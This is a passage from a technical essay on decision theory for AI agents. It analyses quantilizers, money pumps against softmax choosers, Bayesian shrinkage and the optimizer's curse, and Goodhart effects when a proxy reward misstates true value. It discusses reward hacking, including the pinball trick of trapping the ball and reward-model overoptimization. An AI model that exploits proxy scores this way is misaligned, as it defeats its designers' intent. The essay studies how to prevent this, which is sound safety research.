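Thornley's critique concerns whether agents that don't maximize expected utility must be dominated. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* examines the converse, whether maximizing expected utility guarantees that an agent respects dominance. Savage's theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. He treated every set of states as an event, and his axioms require infinitely many states. The resulting probabilities are only finitely additive, so the probabilities of finitely many separate events add up in the usual way, but those of infinitely many may not.

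Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms imply that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller parts that also have positive probability. A single state has no smaller parts, so each state has probability zero, even though all of them together have probability 1. Suppose also that act g yields utility 0 in every state and act f yields utility 1/n in state n, assuming that outcomes come in fine enough gradations. Act f is better in every state. But the first N states together have probability zero, and beyond them the advantage of f is less than 1/N. The expected advantage is therefore less than 1/N for every N, so it is zero. The agent is indifferent between f and g, and g may count as an expected-utility maximum although f dominates it.

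The post proves that such a pair of acts exists for every preference that satisfies Savage's axioms on a countably infinite set of states. For larger infinite sets, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption in set theory. Wakker and Stinchcombe found related violations in the 1990s, but the post claims that the problem is unavoidable in Savage's framework.

The post calls the result "not a money pump." The agent has no cyclic preferences, and whether anyone could exploit its indifference depends on further assumptions about trade. The problem disappears if one restricts the events to a suitable collection and requires countable additivity, as most work in probability does. In a problem with finitely many states, each with positive probability, an improvement in any state raises expected utility, so the tie can't occur. The result is a good reason not to cite Savage's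 axioms, in their original form, as a guarantee against dominated choices. But it doesn't support soft optimizers, because an indifferent maximizer loses no expected utility by taking g, while a quantilizer does lose expected utility, as measured by its own score.

### Trying to pump a randomizing agent

Suppose a softmax chooser with β = 10 holds action 100, and a trader offers to replace it with action 90. The agent can keep what it has or swap, and γ gives these two responses equal weight. Since swapping scores 10 points lower, the agent accepts with probability

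1 / (1 + e^(10/10)) ≈ 0.27

The scores rank the actions in a single order, so the agent has no cyclic preference for the trader to exploit. On one offer, it keeps action 100 about 73% of the time and loses 2.7 points on average.

If the agent refuses, the trader can ask again. The agent makes a fresh draw each time, so the chance that it accepts at least one of ten offers is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. The trader can then sell action 100 back for a fee of 5 points, which the agent accepts about 62% of the time. Completing both trades takes an average of 5.3 offers and leaves the agent where it started, minus the fee.

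A trader who only wants points can get more by asking for them directly than by using the circuit. The agent agrees to hand over 10 points for nothing 27% of the time, so that request brings in 2.7 points on average, against about 0.9 per offer for the circuit. The most profitable demand, about 12.8 points, yields 2.8 per request. The most a trader can expect to gain per request this way is inversely proportional to β, and at β = 1 it is about 0.28 points. A nearly maximizing softmax chooser is therefore only slightly exploitable on each request, though the trader can still make many requests.

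A 0.1-quantilizer facing the same offer always keeps action 100, because keeping scores higher and makes up the whole top tenth of γ. It accepts bad swaps only if γ gives keeping a probability below 0.1, so its vulnerability depends on how often people would make the same mistake. If people in this position accepted 95% of the time, accepting would make up half of the top tenth, and the quantilizer would accept at least one of ten offers with probability 99.9%.

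### What kind of loss counts against the agent

An agent suffers a sure loss if it ends up worse off than under some alternative, however the world and any random draws turn out. The pizza eater and the person at the Allais switch both do, and this is strong evidence of incoherence because the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. The softmax chooser never suffers a sure loss, since it might refuse all of any finite number of offers. But its policy is still dominated, as measured by its own score. If its random draw counts as part of the state of the world, always keeping action 100 does better on 27% of the draws and equally well on the others. This is true of a single offer, so the policy is bad even without repetition.

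An expected loss, such as the 2.7 points on one offer, is just the usual result of giving some probability to a worse action. If the agent were really indifferent between actions 90 and 100, the trader would have taken nothing the agent wanted.

Repeated offers turn this expected loss into a near-certain one, but even a near-certain loss doesn't prove incoherence. An agent that maximizes expected money will always stake everything it has on a fair coin that triples its wealth on heads and wipes it out on tails, because each bet multiplies its expected wealth by 1.5. After ten bets it is bankrupt with probability 99.9%, yet its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This agent does get a tiny chance of enormous wealth in return for near-certain ruin, whereas the softmax chooser gets nothing in return for its risk.

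The pump works so reliably because the agent draws again at every offer. If it drew once and applied the result to all ten offers, the pump would work 27% of the time instead of 96%. A quantilizer that chooses among whole courses of action is protected more generally, because it is at most 1/q times as likely to be pumped as someone acting according to γ. If 1% of the courses in γ include a bad swap, a 0.1-quantilizer makes one at most 10% of the time, even if its score mistakenly rewards bad swaps. An agent whose true utility is U should still refuse every such offer. If U is only a proxy, however, an agent that loses points to a trader may not have lost anything of value.

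## When the score is only a proxy: what a quantilizer maximizes

When the score is only a proxy, a quantilizer with a suitable q in effect maximizes the lowest expected true value consistent with the designer's assumptions about the proxy. Those assumptions are that the hidden cost c is never negative and that it averages at most k under γ.

### From a limit on cost to a cap on probability

Taylor's argument starts from a limit on how much more costly than γ the agent may be. For a chosen q, the agent's expected hidden cost must be at most 1/q times that of γ. The limit must hold for every cost function, because the designer doesn't know the real one:

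Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a), for every c ≥ 0

MIRI explains that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

This looks like infinitely many conditions, one for each cost function, but together they are equivalent to the density-ratio cap:

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, for every action a

If the policy obeys the cap, multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and summing over all actions gives the limit on cost. If the policy breaks the cap on some action a, take the cost function that assigns 1 to a and 0 to all others. The agent's expected cost is then π(a) and that of γ is γ(a), so the agent's expected cost is more than 1/q times γ's.

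In the example with 100 equally likely actions, an agent that took action 100 a fifth of the time would break the limit for q = 0.1. If only action 100 caused hidden harm, the agent would cause that harm 20 times as often as someone acting according to γ, and the limit allows at most 10 times as often.

### The best policy under the cap

Many policies obey the cap, including γ itself. The one with the highest expected U gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, which is γ(a)/q, then does the same for each next-best action until no probability is left. The probability runs out when these actions have a total probability of q under γ, so this policy is the q-quantilizer.

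No policy within the cap has a higher expected U than the quantilizer. Any other policy within the cap gives some action in the top fraction less probability than the cap allows, and gives the difference to lower-ranked actions. Moving that probability back up can't lower expected U, and it raises it unless the actions are tied.

A quantilizer therefore maximizes its expected proxy score subject to a limit on expected hidden cost. The designer still needs to know which q to choose and why the limit should take this form, and can answer both questions by considering the worst case.

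### The worst case

For a given policy π, consider how much damage a hidden cost averaging k under γ could do. Charging action a an amount x uses up γ(a) · x of that average and costs the agent π(a) · x. The damage is greatest if the whole cost falls on the action with the highest ratio of π(a) to γ(a). That action then has a hidden cost of k/γ(a), and the agent's expected cost is k times the ratio. The lowest expected true value that the policy could have, which is its guarantee, is therefore

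Σ π(a) · U(a) − k · max π(a)/γ(a)

where the maximum is over all actions. The costs may depend on the agent's probabilities here, but not on the outcome of its random draw.

The policy with the best guarantee, the maximin policy, is always a quantilizer. For any value of the largest ratio, 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U, so the designer only has to find the best q. Carey credits Taylor with this optimality result and adds that a policy has no guarantee if it might take an action that never occurs under γ. Such an action could do any amount of hidden harm without affecting the average harm under γ.

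Now let k = 1 in the example. A quantilizer that uses the top n actions has an average proxy score of (201 − n)/2 and a largest ratio of 100/n.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | 10 | 85.5 |
| 0.14-quantilizer | 93.5 | 7.14 | 86.36 |
| 0.15-quantilizer | 93 | 6.67 | 86.33 |
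| 0.5-quantilizer | 75.5 | 2 | 73.5 |
| Imitation | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |

The best choice is q = 0.14. Adding one more action to the top group raises the guarantee only if that action's proxy score is higher than the current guarantee. The top 13 actions guarantee 86.31, so adding action 87 helps. The top 14 guarantee 86.36, so adding action 86 would lower the guarantee slightly.

These guarantees hold only on average. If action 100 has the hidden cost of 100, the 0.14-quantilizer still takes it one time in 14 and gets nothing. The guarantees also limit risk only to a multiple of the risk under γ. If people acting normally cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer might cause it once in 10,000.

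### The least favorable cost

Could some other kind of policy guarantee more than 86.36? To see that it couldn't, suppose the hidden cost is

c(i) = i − 86.36 for actions 87 to 100, and 0 for the rest

This takes 13.64 from action 100, 12.64 from action 99, and so on down to 0.64 from action 87. The costs add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they average 1 under γ, the most k allows. The top 14 actions now all have a true value of 86.36, and none of the others is worth more than 86. No policy, random or not, can get more than 86.36 against these costs, and the 0.14-quantilizer gets at least that much for any costs k allows.

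The same numbers can also describe a belief about which action has a single large hidden harm. Suppose exactly one action has a hidden harm that lowers its true value by 100, and the probability that it is action i is (i − 86.36)/100 for each of the top 14. The probability is then 13.64% for action 100 and 0.64% for action 87, and the 14 probabilities add up to 1. Each of the top 14 actions again has an expected true value of 86.36.

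An expected-utility maximizer with this belief would have no reason to prefer any of the 14 actions to another, so drawing one at random, as the 0.14-quantilizer does, would be a best response to the belief. So would always taking action 100, but the expected true value of doing that could fall to 0 if the belief were wrong. Because the quantilizer gives the 14 actions equal probabilities, no other pattern of losses can push its expected true value below what it is under this belief.

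### The complete class theorem

This link between a cautious policy and a belief is an instance of a general result in statistics. A policy is called Bayes if it has the best expected result under some prior, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any policy that is not Bayes, there is a Bayes policy whose risk, or expected loss, is no higher in any state. *The main theorems of decision theory* defines a class of policies as essentially complete if, for any policy outside it, some policy inside it is at least as good, and as complete if some policy inside it is better.

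With finitely many states the relation is tighter. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give two results for this case:

- Every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior.
- A rule that is Bayes for a prior giving every state a positive probability is admissible.

The second result holds because a rule that dominated the Bayes rule would have a better average under that prior.

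The notes illustrate the connection with the problem of guessing which of two urns a ball came from, given its color. Urn 1 has 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green, and urn 2 has 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss is 10 for wrongly guessing urn 2 and 6 for wrongly guessing urn 1. Red suggests urn 2 and green suggests urn 1, but blue is less clear. Always guessing urn 2 on blue gives an expected loss of 3 when the ball came from urn 1, and always guessing urn 1 on blue gives 3.6 when it came from urn 2. The rule with the best worst case guesses urn 1 on blue with probability 9/22, and its expected loss is about 2.18 for either urn. It is also a Bayes rule under a prior that gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11, because both guesses then have the same expected loss after a blue ball.

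Such a prior is called least favorable, because even the best response to it does worse than the best response to any other prior. The belief about the 14 actions plays the same role for the quantilizer. So quantilizing and maximizing expected utility are not entirely separate choices. An admissible quantilizer maximizes expected true value under some belief about the hidden cost, though it doesn't maximize the expected value of U.

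The theorem doesn't imply that anyone should hold this belief. The least favorable prior gives the highest-scoring actions the greatest chance of a hidden cost because a cost there would do the most damage to an agent pursuing U. A designer with a more informed prior over costs might prefer a different policy.

### Which quantilizers are dominated

A policy dominates a quantilizer across true values only if it does at least as well under every cost function that is never negative and averages at most 1 under γ. Every such function is a weighted average of the 101 cases in which one action has a hidden cost of 100 or none has any. A policy's expected true value is linear in the costs, so a policy that does at least as well as another in all 101 cases does at least as well across the whole set.

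The 0.14-quantilizer dominates the 0.15-quantilizer. Its average proxy score is higher by 0.5. It takes each of the top 14 actions with probability 1/14 instead of 1/15, an increase of about 0.0048, so hidden costs can reduce its advantage by at most 0.48. It therefore does better by at least 0.02 under every cost function in the set.

The maximizer doesn't dominate the 0.15-quantilizer. If action 100 has a hidden cost of 100, the maximizer gets 0 and the 0.15-quantilizer gets 86.33.

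No belief about the costs could justify q = 0.15 either. For the 0.15-quantilizer to be a best response, actions 86 to 100 would have to tie, so each action i in that range would need an expected hidden cost of at least i − 86. These costs would average at least 1.05 under γ, which is above the limit set by k. The same is true of any q above 0.14, since such a quantilizer sometimes takes action 86. All of these quantilizers, including imitation, are therefore dominated.

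A quantilizer with q of 0.14 or less is admissible. For q = 0.14, consider a prior in which each action i in the top 14 has a (i − 86.9)/100 chance of carrying a hidden cost of 100. These chances add up to 92.4%, and the prior spreads the remaining 7.6% over the other 86 actions and the case with no hidden cost. The top 14 actions then tie at an expected value of 86.9, and no other action is worth more than 86, so the 0.14-quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this prior. It is therefore admissible, because the prior gives every case a positive probability. For a smaller q, the same construction works with a higher cut-off.

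The charge that maximizers dominate quantilizers depends on how far U can be trusted. With k = 0, U is the true value under γ, and the maximizer dominates every quantilizer that might take a worse action. The maximizer stops dominating the quantilizer that uses the top n actions once k exceeds n/200. For the 0.14-quantilizer, this threshold is k = 0.07, where action 100 could have a hidden cost of 7, leaving both policies with an expected true value of 93. Once k exceeds 0.5, the maximizer dominates no quantilizer, not even imitation.

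When k is between 0.07 and 0.91, the 0.14-quantilizer is still dominated, for example by the 0.13-quantilizer. So showing that a particular soft optimizer is too soft doesn't show that one should maximize U. The claim that the maximizer dominates that optimizer is much stronger. It assumes that U is nearly accurate, on average, for the actions people ordinarily take, and that the highest-scoring action can't be worse than this average allows.

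### When the proxy may also understate value

So far the proxy could only overstate true value, but Carey's analysis also lets it understate true value. In what he calls a robust reward problem, an agent has a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a distribution of human demonstrations, and a set of possible implicit rewards. The implicit reward is whatever the designer cares about that U leaves out, so it equals −c, and the distribution of demonstrations serves as γ. The demonstrations are k-adequate for an implicit reward if that reward averages at least −k over them. This is the assumption that hidden costs average at most k, except that c may now be negative. When c is negative, the action has a hidden benefit of −c that the proxy leaves out.

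Carey's pinball task shows how a proxy might err only by scoring behavior too highly. The in-game score measures what the designer wants except when the player traps the ball between two bumpers and nudges the table to keep it there. The designer dislikes this trick, so the implicit reward is negative when the player uses it and zero otherwise.

Hidden benefits matter because the assumption about k limits only the average hidden cost under γ. In that average, benefits on ordinary actions can offset large costs on the actions that a quantilizer favors. Suppose actions 51 to 100 are each worth 50 less than their scores, and actions 1 to 50 are each worth 50 more. The hidden cost then averages zero under γ. Imitation gets 50.5 and the maximizer gets 50, but the 0.14-quantilizer gets only 43.5. It never picks the actions with hidden benefits, and most of the actions it does pick score lower than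 action 100.

If no hidden benefit can exceed some limit b, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee is lower:

expected U − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

With b = 1 and k = 1, the worst case for the 0.14-quantilizer is a hidden cost of 199 on one of its 14 actions and a hidden benefit of 1 on every other action. Its guarantee falls from 86.36 to 80.21. The best choice is now q = 0.2, which guarantees 81.5. A designer who allows for even small hidden benefits should therefore stay closer to γ.

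If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose the overused action has a hidden cost and the underused one has a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel under γ. Scaling both up leaves the average under γ unchanged but increases the policy's expected loss without limit. For example, if action 100 has a hidden cost of 2,000 and action 1 has a hidden benefit of 2,000, imitation still gets 50.5, while the 0.14-quantilizer gets about −49.

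Carey also considers the case where any action's hidden harm is at most B but its hidden benefit is unlimited. In the example, the maximizer then guarantees 100 − B, since action 100 can lose at most B, and imitation guarantees 49.5 as before. Carey's proof shows that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two numbers. His theorem, as printed, makes the stronger claim that every policy's worst case is below both numbers, which can't be right because the better of the two policies is a counterexample.

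For k = 1, the best guarantees under these different assumptions are as follows.

| What the designer assumes about each action | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden benefits, costs unlimited | 0.14-quantilizer | 86.36 |
| Hidden benefits up to 1, costs unlimited | 0.2-quantilizer | 81.5 |
| Hidden costs up to 50, benefits unlimited | Maximizer | 50 |
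| Hidden costs up to 100, benefits unlimited | Imitation | 49.5 |
| Costs and benefits both unlimited | Imitation | 49.5 |

A quantilizer can still be useful to a designer who can put a limit on hidden costs. Carey's result suggests otherwise only because it also allows unlimited hidden benefits. In the example, if there are no hidden benefits and no action can have a hidden cost above 20, the maximizer guarantees 80 and the 0.14-quantilizer still guarantees 86.36. The maximizer has the better guarantee only if the limit is below 13.64, the amount that the least favorable cost takes from action 100.

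Carey also warns that combining imitation with optimization doesn't by itself guarantee a limit on the loss. Many algorithms choose the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy score and a reward for resembling the demonstrations. If the actions form a continuum, that action may have zero probability under the demonstrations, so the algorithm could incur an unlimited loss however much weight it puts on imitation.

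### Other assumptions about the proxy

Fixing only the average of the hidden cost still allows very extreme errors. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also limit the size of the errors. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, and they fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward there. The proxy can then overestimate or underestimate the true reward. They look for the policy with the best worst case over every true reward that fits these conditions.

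Suppose the proxy is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let m be the expected rescaled proxy score of policy π. The guaranteed improvement in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, is then

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy γ, Σ (π(a) − γ(a))²/γ(a). It measures the overall departure from γ, whereas the quantilizer's penalty depends only on the action it favors most relative to γ. As with a quantilizer, the guarantee holds only for policies that take only actions γ might also take.

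For the 100 actions with r = 0.9, the formula guarantees that the 0.14-quantilizer improves on γ by about 0.48 standard deviations, while the maximizer could do 2.7 standard deviations worse than γ. The best quantilizer, which uses about the top 30 actions, guarantees an improvement of roughly 0.69. The best policy of any kind guarantees about 0.79. It chooses among roughly the top half of the actions, with probabilities that increase linearly with the score.

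The quantilizer's flat top and sharp cut-off are therefore the best response to one kind of ignorance, in which all the hidden harm might come from a single action. Caution in general does not require them. A designer who knows more about how the proxy goes wrong can do better with a soft optimizer of a different shape, even though the 0.14-quantilizer is optimal under Taylor's assumption.

### Who supplies k

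Calculating the best q requires an estimate of k. The score can't provide one, because k measures what the score leaves out. The designer could draw actions from γ and ask people to judge their true value, but a small sample will often miss a rare action that does great harm. If one of the 100 actions does 100 units of hidden harm, 50 random draws will miss it 61% of the time, and 100 draws will miss it 37% of the time. Confidence in k must therefore rest largely on an argument about why ordinary behavior is safe.

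Some mistakes about k matter more than others. For different values of k, the table compares what the designer gets from the best q with what they get by keeping q = 0.14.

| Actual k | Best q | Best guarantee | Guarantee at q = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 93.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 96 | 92.79 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 86.36 | 86.36 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 55.78 | 22.07 |

A designer who assumes that k is 1 loses about 3 points of guaranteed value if k is really 0.1, and nearly 34 points if it is really 10. A designer unsure of k should therefore lean toward a larger q, at least in this example. If k might be above 50.5, even imitation could have a negative expected true value, and doing nothing would be safer if it is worth 0.

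One alternative is to estimate where the proxy is unreliable and correct it there. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling from a language model. According to the paper, best-of-N is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, which is close to what the designer of a quantilizer assumes about γ. Earlier work addressed this by keeping the choice of response close to the language model's own distribution. The paper instead lowers the estimated reward of responses where that estimate is uncertain. A quantilizer needs no such uncertainty estimate for individual actions, but without one it treats every high-scoring action as equally suspect.

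### Who supplies γ

The guarantee also depends on γ being the distribution that the designer trusts. If γ is meant to describe how people act, the agent will usually have to learn it from examples and will only approximate it. Carey notes that a quantilizer in practice has only samples from the demonstrations and only approximates the top fraction, so the theorems don't strictly apply.

The direction of the imitator's error matters. Suppose the people in the example never take action 100, because they know it is disastrous. An imitator with limited data on them can't rule out that they would take it, so it gives the action a probability of 1%. A 0.14-quantilizer built on this imitator then takes action 100 one time in 14. The designer may be right that hidden costs average at most 1 when people choose the actions, but that average doesn't limit the cost of an action people never take.

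*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for agents that use a KL penalty to stay close to an imitator of a trusted person. If the imitator is Bayesian, averaging over hypotheses about that person, the penalty keeps the agent only from actions the imitator can rule out for them. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator instead, which roughly implements "Don't do anything I might never do." Under suitable conditions, a KL penalty based on this imitator restrains the agent at least as strongly as one based on the person's real policy.

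The same idea would preserve the quantilizer's guarantee. If the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, then a policy that gives each action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability also gives it at most 1/q times the human probability. But if the imitator gives some actions too little probability, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and a quantilizer based on it may be unable to assign all of its own probability without breaking the cap. For KL-penalized agents, the paper solves this by letting the agent decline to act and ask for help, though it acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight could be a significant drawback.

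## Whether to correct the proxy by Bayesian shrinkage instead

A designer who can assign a probability to each possible error in the proxy doesn't need a quantilizer. They can estimate the true value of each action from those probabilities and take the action with the highest estimate. By the designer's own probabilities, no soft optimizer has a higher expected true value, because the proof that randomizing can't raise expected utility applies to the true value V as well as to the proxy U. It is unclear whether anyone can supply probabilities accurate enough to rely on when maximizing.

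### The optimizer's curse

An agent that takes the highest-scoring action tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if the scores are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. In their simplest case, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that alternative is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 alternatives, as *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* notes, the disappointment is about two standard deviations. With 100 it is about 2.5.

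The curse is weaker when the alternatives' true values differ, because the best alternative is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but their 2007 *Correction* revised it after a reader pointed out an error in the simulation.

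*Embedded Agency* treats the optimizer's curse as another name for regressional Goodhart. The curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If all three alternatives are worthless, the chooser is wrong about what they will get but couldn't have chosen better.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the true value, V. The agent starts with a prior for V, states how accurate the scores are, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability distribution for V given the scores (the posterior). It then takes the action with the highest posterior mean.

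The calculation is simplest with normal distributions. Suppose that, before seeing any scores, the agent thinks an action's true value has mean m and variance s². The score U equals V plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance t². This error is the hidden cost c, which can now be negative. If the score is u, the posterior density of V at v is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)²/(2s²) − (u − v)²/(2t²))

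The exponent is quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the v at which the exponent is highest. At that point (v − m)/s² = (u − v)/t², which gives

E(V | U = u) = m + (u − m) · s²/(s² + t²)

The agent therefore pulls every score toward the prior mean, and pulls unreliable scores further.

Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1. Action A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and action B scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for A and 1.5 × 1/1.25 = 1.2 for B, so the agent takes B even though A scores twice as high.

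If both error variances were 1, the posterior means would be 1.5 and 0.75, and A would still rank higher. When all the scores are equally reliable and every action has the same prior, this kind of shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. In the example with 100 actions, the agent would still take action 100.

Randomizing helps less than knowing which scores are reliable. If γ gives A and B equal weight, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes A, for an expected true value of 0.6. Raising q makes it take B some of the time, but even at q = 1, where it simply imitates γ, the expected true value is only 0.9, compared with 1.2 for shrinkage, which always takes B. The designer could have the quantilizer rank actions by posterior mean instead of by U, but would then have no reason to let it choose anything other than B.

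A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels add the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who knew that such boxes usually hold about 45 coins, give or take 5, would shrink the estimate for the box labeled 60 to about 49 and choose the box labeled 50.

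If the prior and the error variances are right, choosing by posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse. Whatever scores the agent sees, the posterior mean of the action it picks is that action's expected true value given those scores, so the average disappointment is zero, however many actions there are.

### What a prior recommends for the 100 actions

Suppose the designer is sure that exactly one of the 100 actions has a true value 100 points below its proxy score, and thinks each action is equally likely to be that one. Every action's expected true value is then 1 point below its proxy score. Action 100 has an expected true value of 99, compared with 92.5 for the 0.14-quantilizer.

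Now suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that action 100 has the cost, and divides the other 50% equally among the remaining actions. Action 100 is now worth only 50, and the best choice is action 99, which is worth 98.5. The 0.14-quantilizer gets 89.5.

| Policy | Cost equally likely anywhere | Cost on action 100 half the time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 100 | 99 | 50 | 0 |
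| Always take action 99 | 98 | 98.5 | −1 |
| 0.14-quantilizer | 92.5 | 89.5 | 86.36 |

The quantilizer ties with the best fixed action under the least favorable belief, and it can at best tie under any other prior. If the designer knows that one of the two priors in the table is right but not which, always taking action 99 dominates the quantilizer across the two.

However, the best fixed action can depend on small details of the prior. If the remaining probability is divided equally among the other actions, action 99 becomes better than action 100 once the chance that action 100 has the penalty exceeds about 2%. A designer who wrongly treats all the actions as equally likely to have the penalty could lose nearly half the available value by taking action 100. The quantilizer's expected true value differs by only 3 points between the two priors.

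### When the highest scores are the least reliable

A Bayesian agent can also learn to distrust very high scores. Suppose again that true values have mean 0 and variance 1. For 90% of actions the error variance is 0.25, but for the other 10% it is 100, and the agent can't tell which actions are which. A reliable score is very unlikely to be as high as 5, so a score of 5 almost certainly comes from one of the unreliable 10%.

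| Score | Chance that the score is reliable | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 1.51 |
| 2.7 | 82% | 1.77 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.07 |

The agent prefers an action that scores 2.7 to one that scores 5. An agent that overlooked the unreliable 10% would take the one that scores 5, expecting a true value of 4 and getting 0.07 on average. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers to the field, describes a similar pattern when a separate error size is drawn for each action. The expected true value is highest at moderate scores and falls back toward the prior mean at very high ones.

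How the agent should treat still higher scores depends on how often extreme errors occur. The errors in the table's example have normal tails, so the expected true value eventually rises again, reaching 1.98 at a score of 200. An agent that searched widely enough to find an action with that score would take it. If extreme errors were more common than a normal distribution implies, the agent should attribute the score of 200 to error and prefer the action that scores 2.7. Data on ordinary actions would hardly help the designer choose between these two models of the errors.

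*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) works out when selecting for very high scores stops helping, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. With normal distributions, large deviations quickly become rare, and less than 1% of outcomes at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. A very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. With heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are much more common, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from either the true value or the error.

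They find that if the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected true value keeps rising as the agent selects harder, whatever the tail of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value eventually falls back to what it would be with no selection. A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the exact conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the analysis of heavy tails to KL penalties.

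These results count against quantilizers with a very small q as well as against maximizing U. A quantilizer that ranks actions by U also selects for high scores, so if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, its expected true value falls back to γ's average as q approaches zero. A Bayesian agent that knew both distributions would pick an action with a more moderate score, so heavy tails are a problem for shrinkage only if the agent models them incorrectly.

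Some evidence suggests that the simple normal model is wrong for learned rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same shrinkage formula and points out that, if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the proxy. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rises and then falls, so either the noise has a different distribution or other kinds of Goodhart are involved.

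The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that proxies typically fail because they behave differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifeless replicas of people far outnumber real people. Thomas and Kwa themselves expect complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

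If the error isn't independent of the true value V, even light-tailed errors can make high scores uninformative. Suppose V has mean 0 and variance 1, and the score has a normal error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, but no error otherwise. The error averages zero for every V. Yet nearly all very high scores belong to actions with V between −1 and 1, so the expected true value approaches 1 as the score rises. If the error had variance 4 for every action, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies these outcomes without assuming independence.

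### When the prior is wrong

The *AISC team report* concludes that maximizing expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. But an actual agent can only estimate those beliefs, so its posterior mean is itself a proxy for the well-calibrated one. Maximizing that proxy favors actions that the prior happens to overrate, so Goodhart's law applies again. Adding a prior over possible priors would lead to the same problem. The team still expects the Bayesian correction to reduce the damage, because the agent starts closer to the right answer.

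For example, suppose an agent wants the coin that is most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin does so 75% of the time. It also has 99 unfamiliar coins, which are all fair, but its prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. It tosses each of these coins three times. At least one is almost certain to land heads all three times, and the posterior mean for that coin is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%. The agent therefore passes over the known coin for one that will land heads only half the time. It makes this mistake even though it follows Bayes' rule at every step, and adding more fair coins would make the mistake more certain.

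In this case the agent can use the tosses to correct its prior. If every bias were equally likely, about 25 of the 99 coins would land heads three times, but only about 12 will. The agent could learn from this that most of the coins are close to fair. Estimating the prior from all the options together is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use it.

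The proxy scores alone don't determine how much to shrink them. In the normal model, their variance is s² + t², and the scores don't show how much of it is error (t²). A variance of 5 could mean s² = 4 and t² = 1, or s² = 1 and t² = 4. A score 5 points above the mean should shrink to 4 points above it in the first case and 1 point above it in the second. Telling these cases apart requires checking the true values of some of the actions, or scoring the same actions again with independent errors, though rescoring won't reveal an error that recurs every time.

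The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) accept that posterior means remove the curse, but ask where the probability distributions would come from. They propose aiming for a good-enough result that would survive large errors in the estimates.

### Spreading doubt over several utility functions

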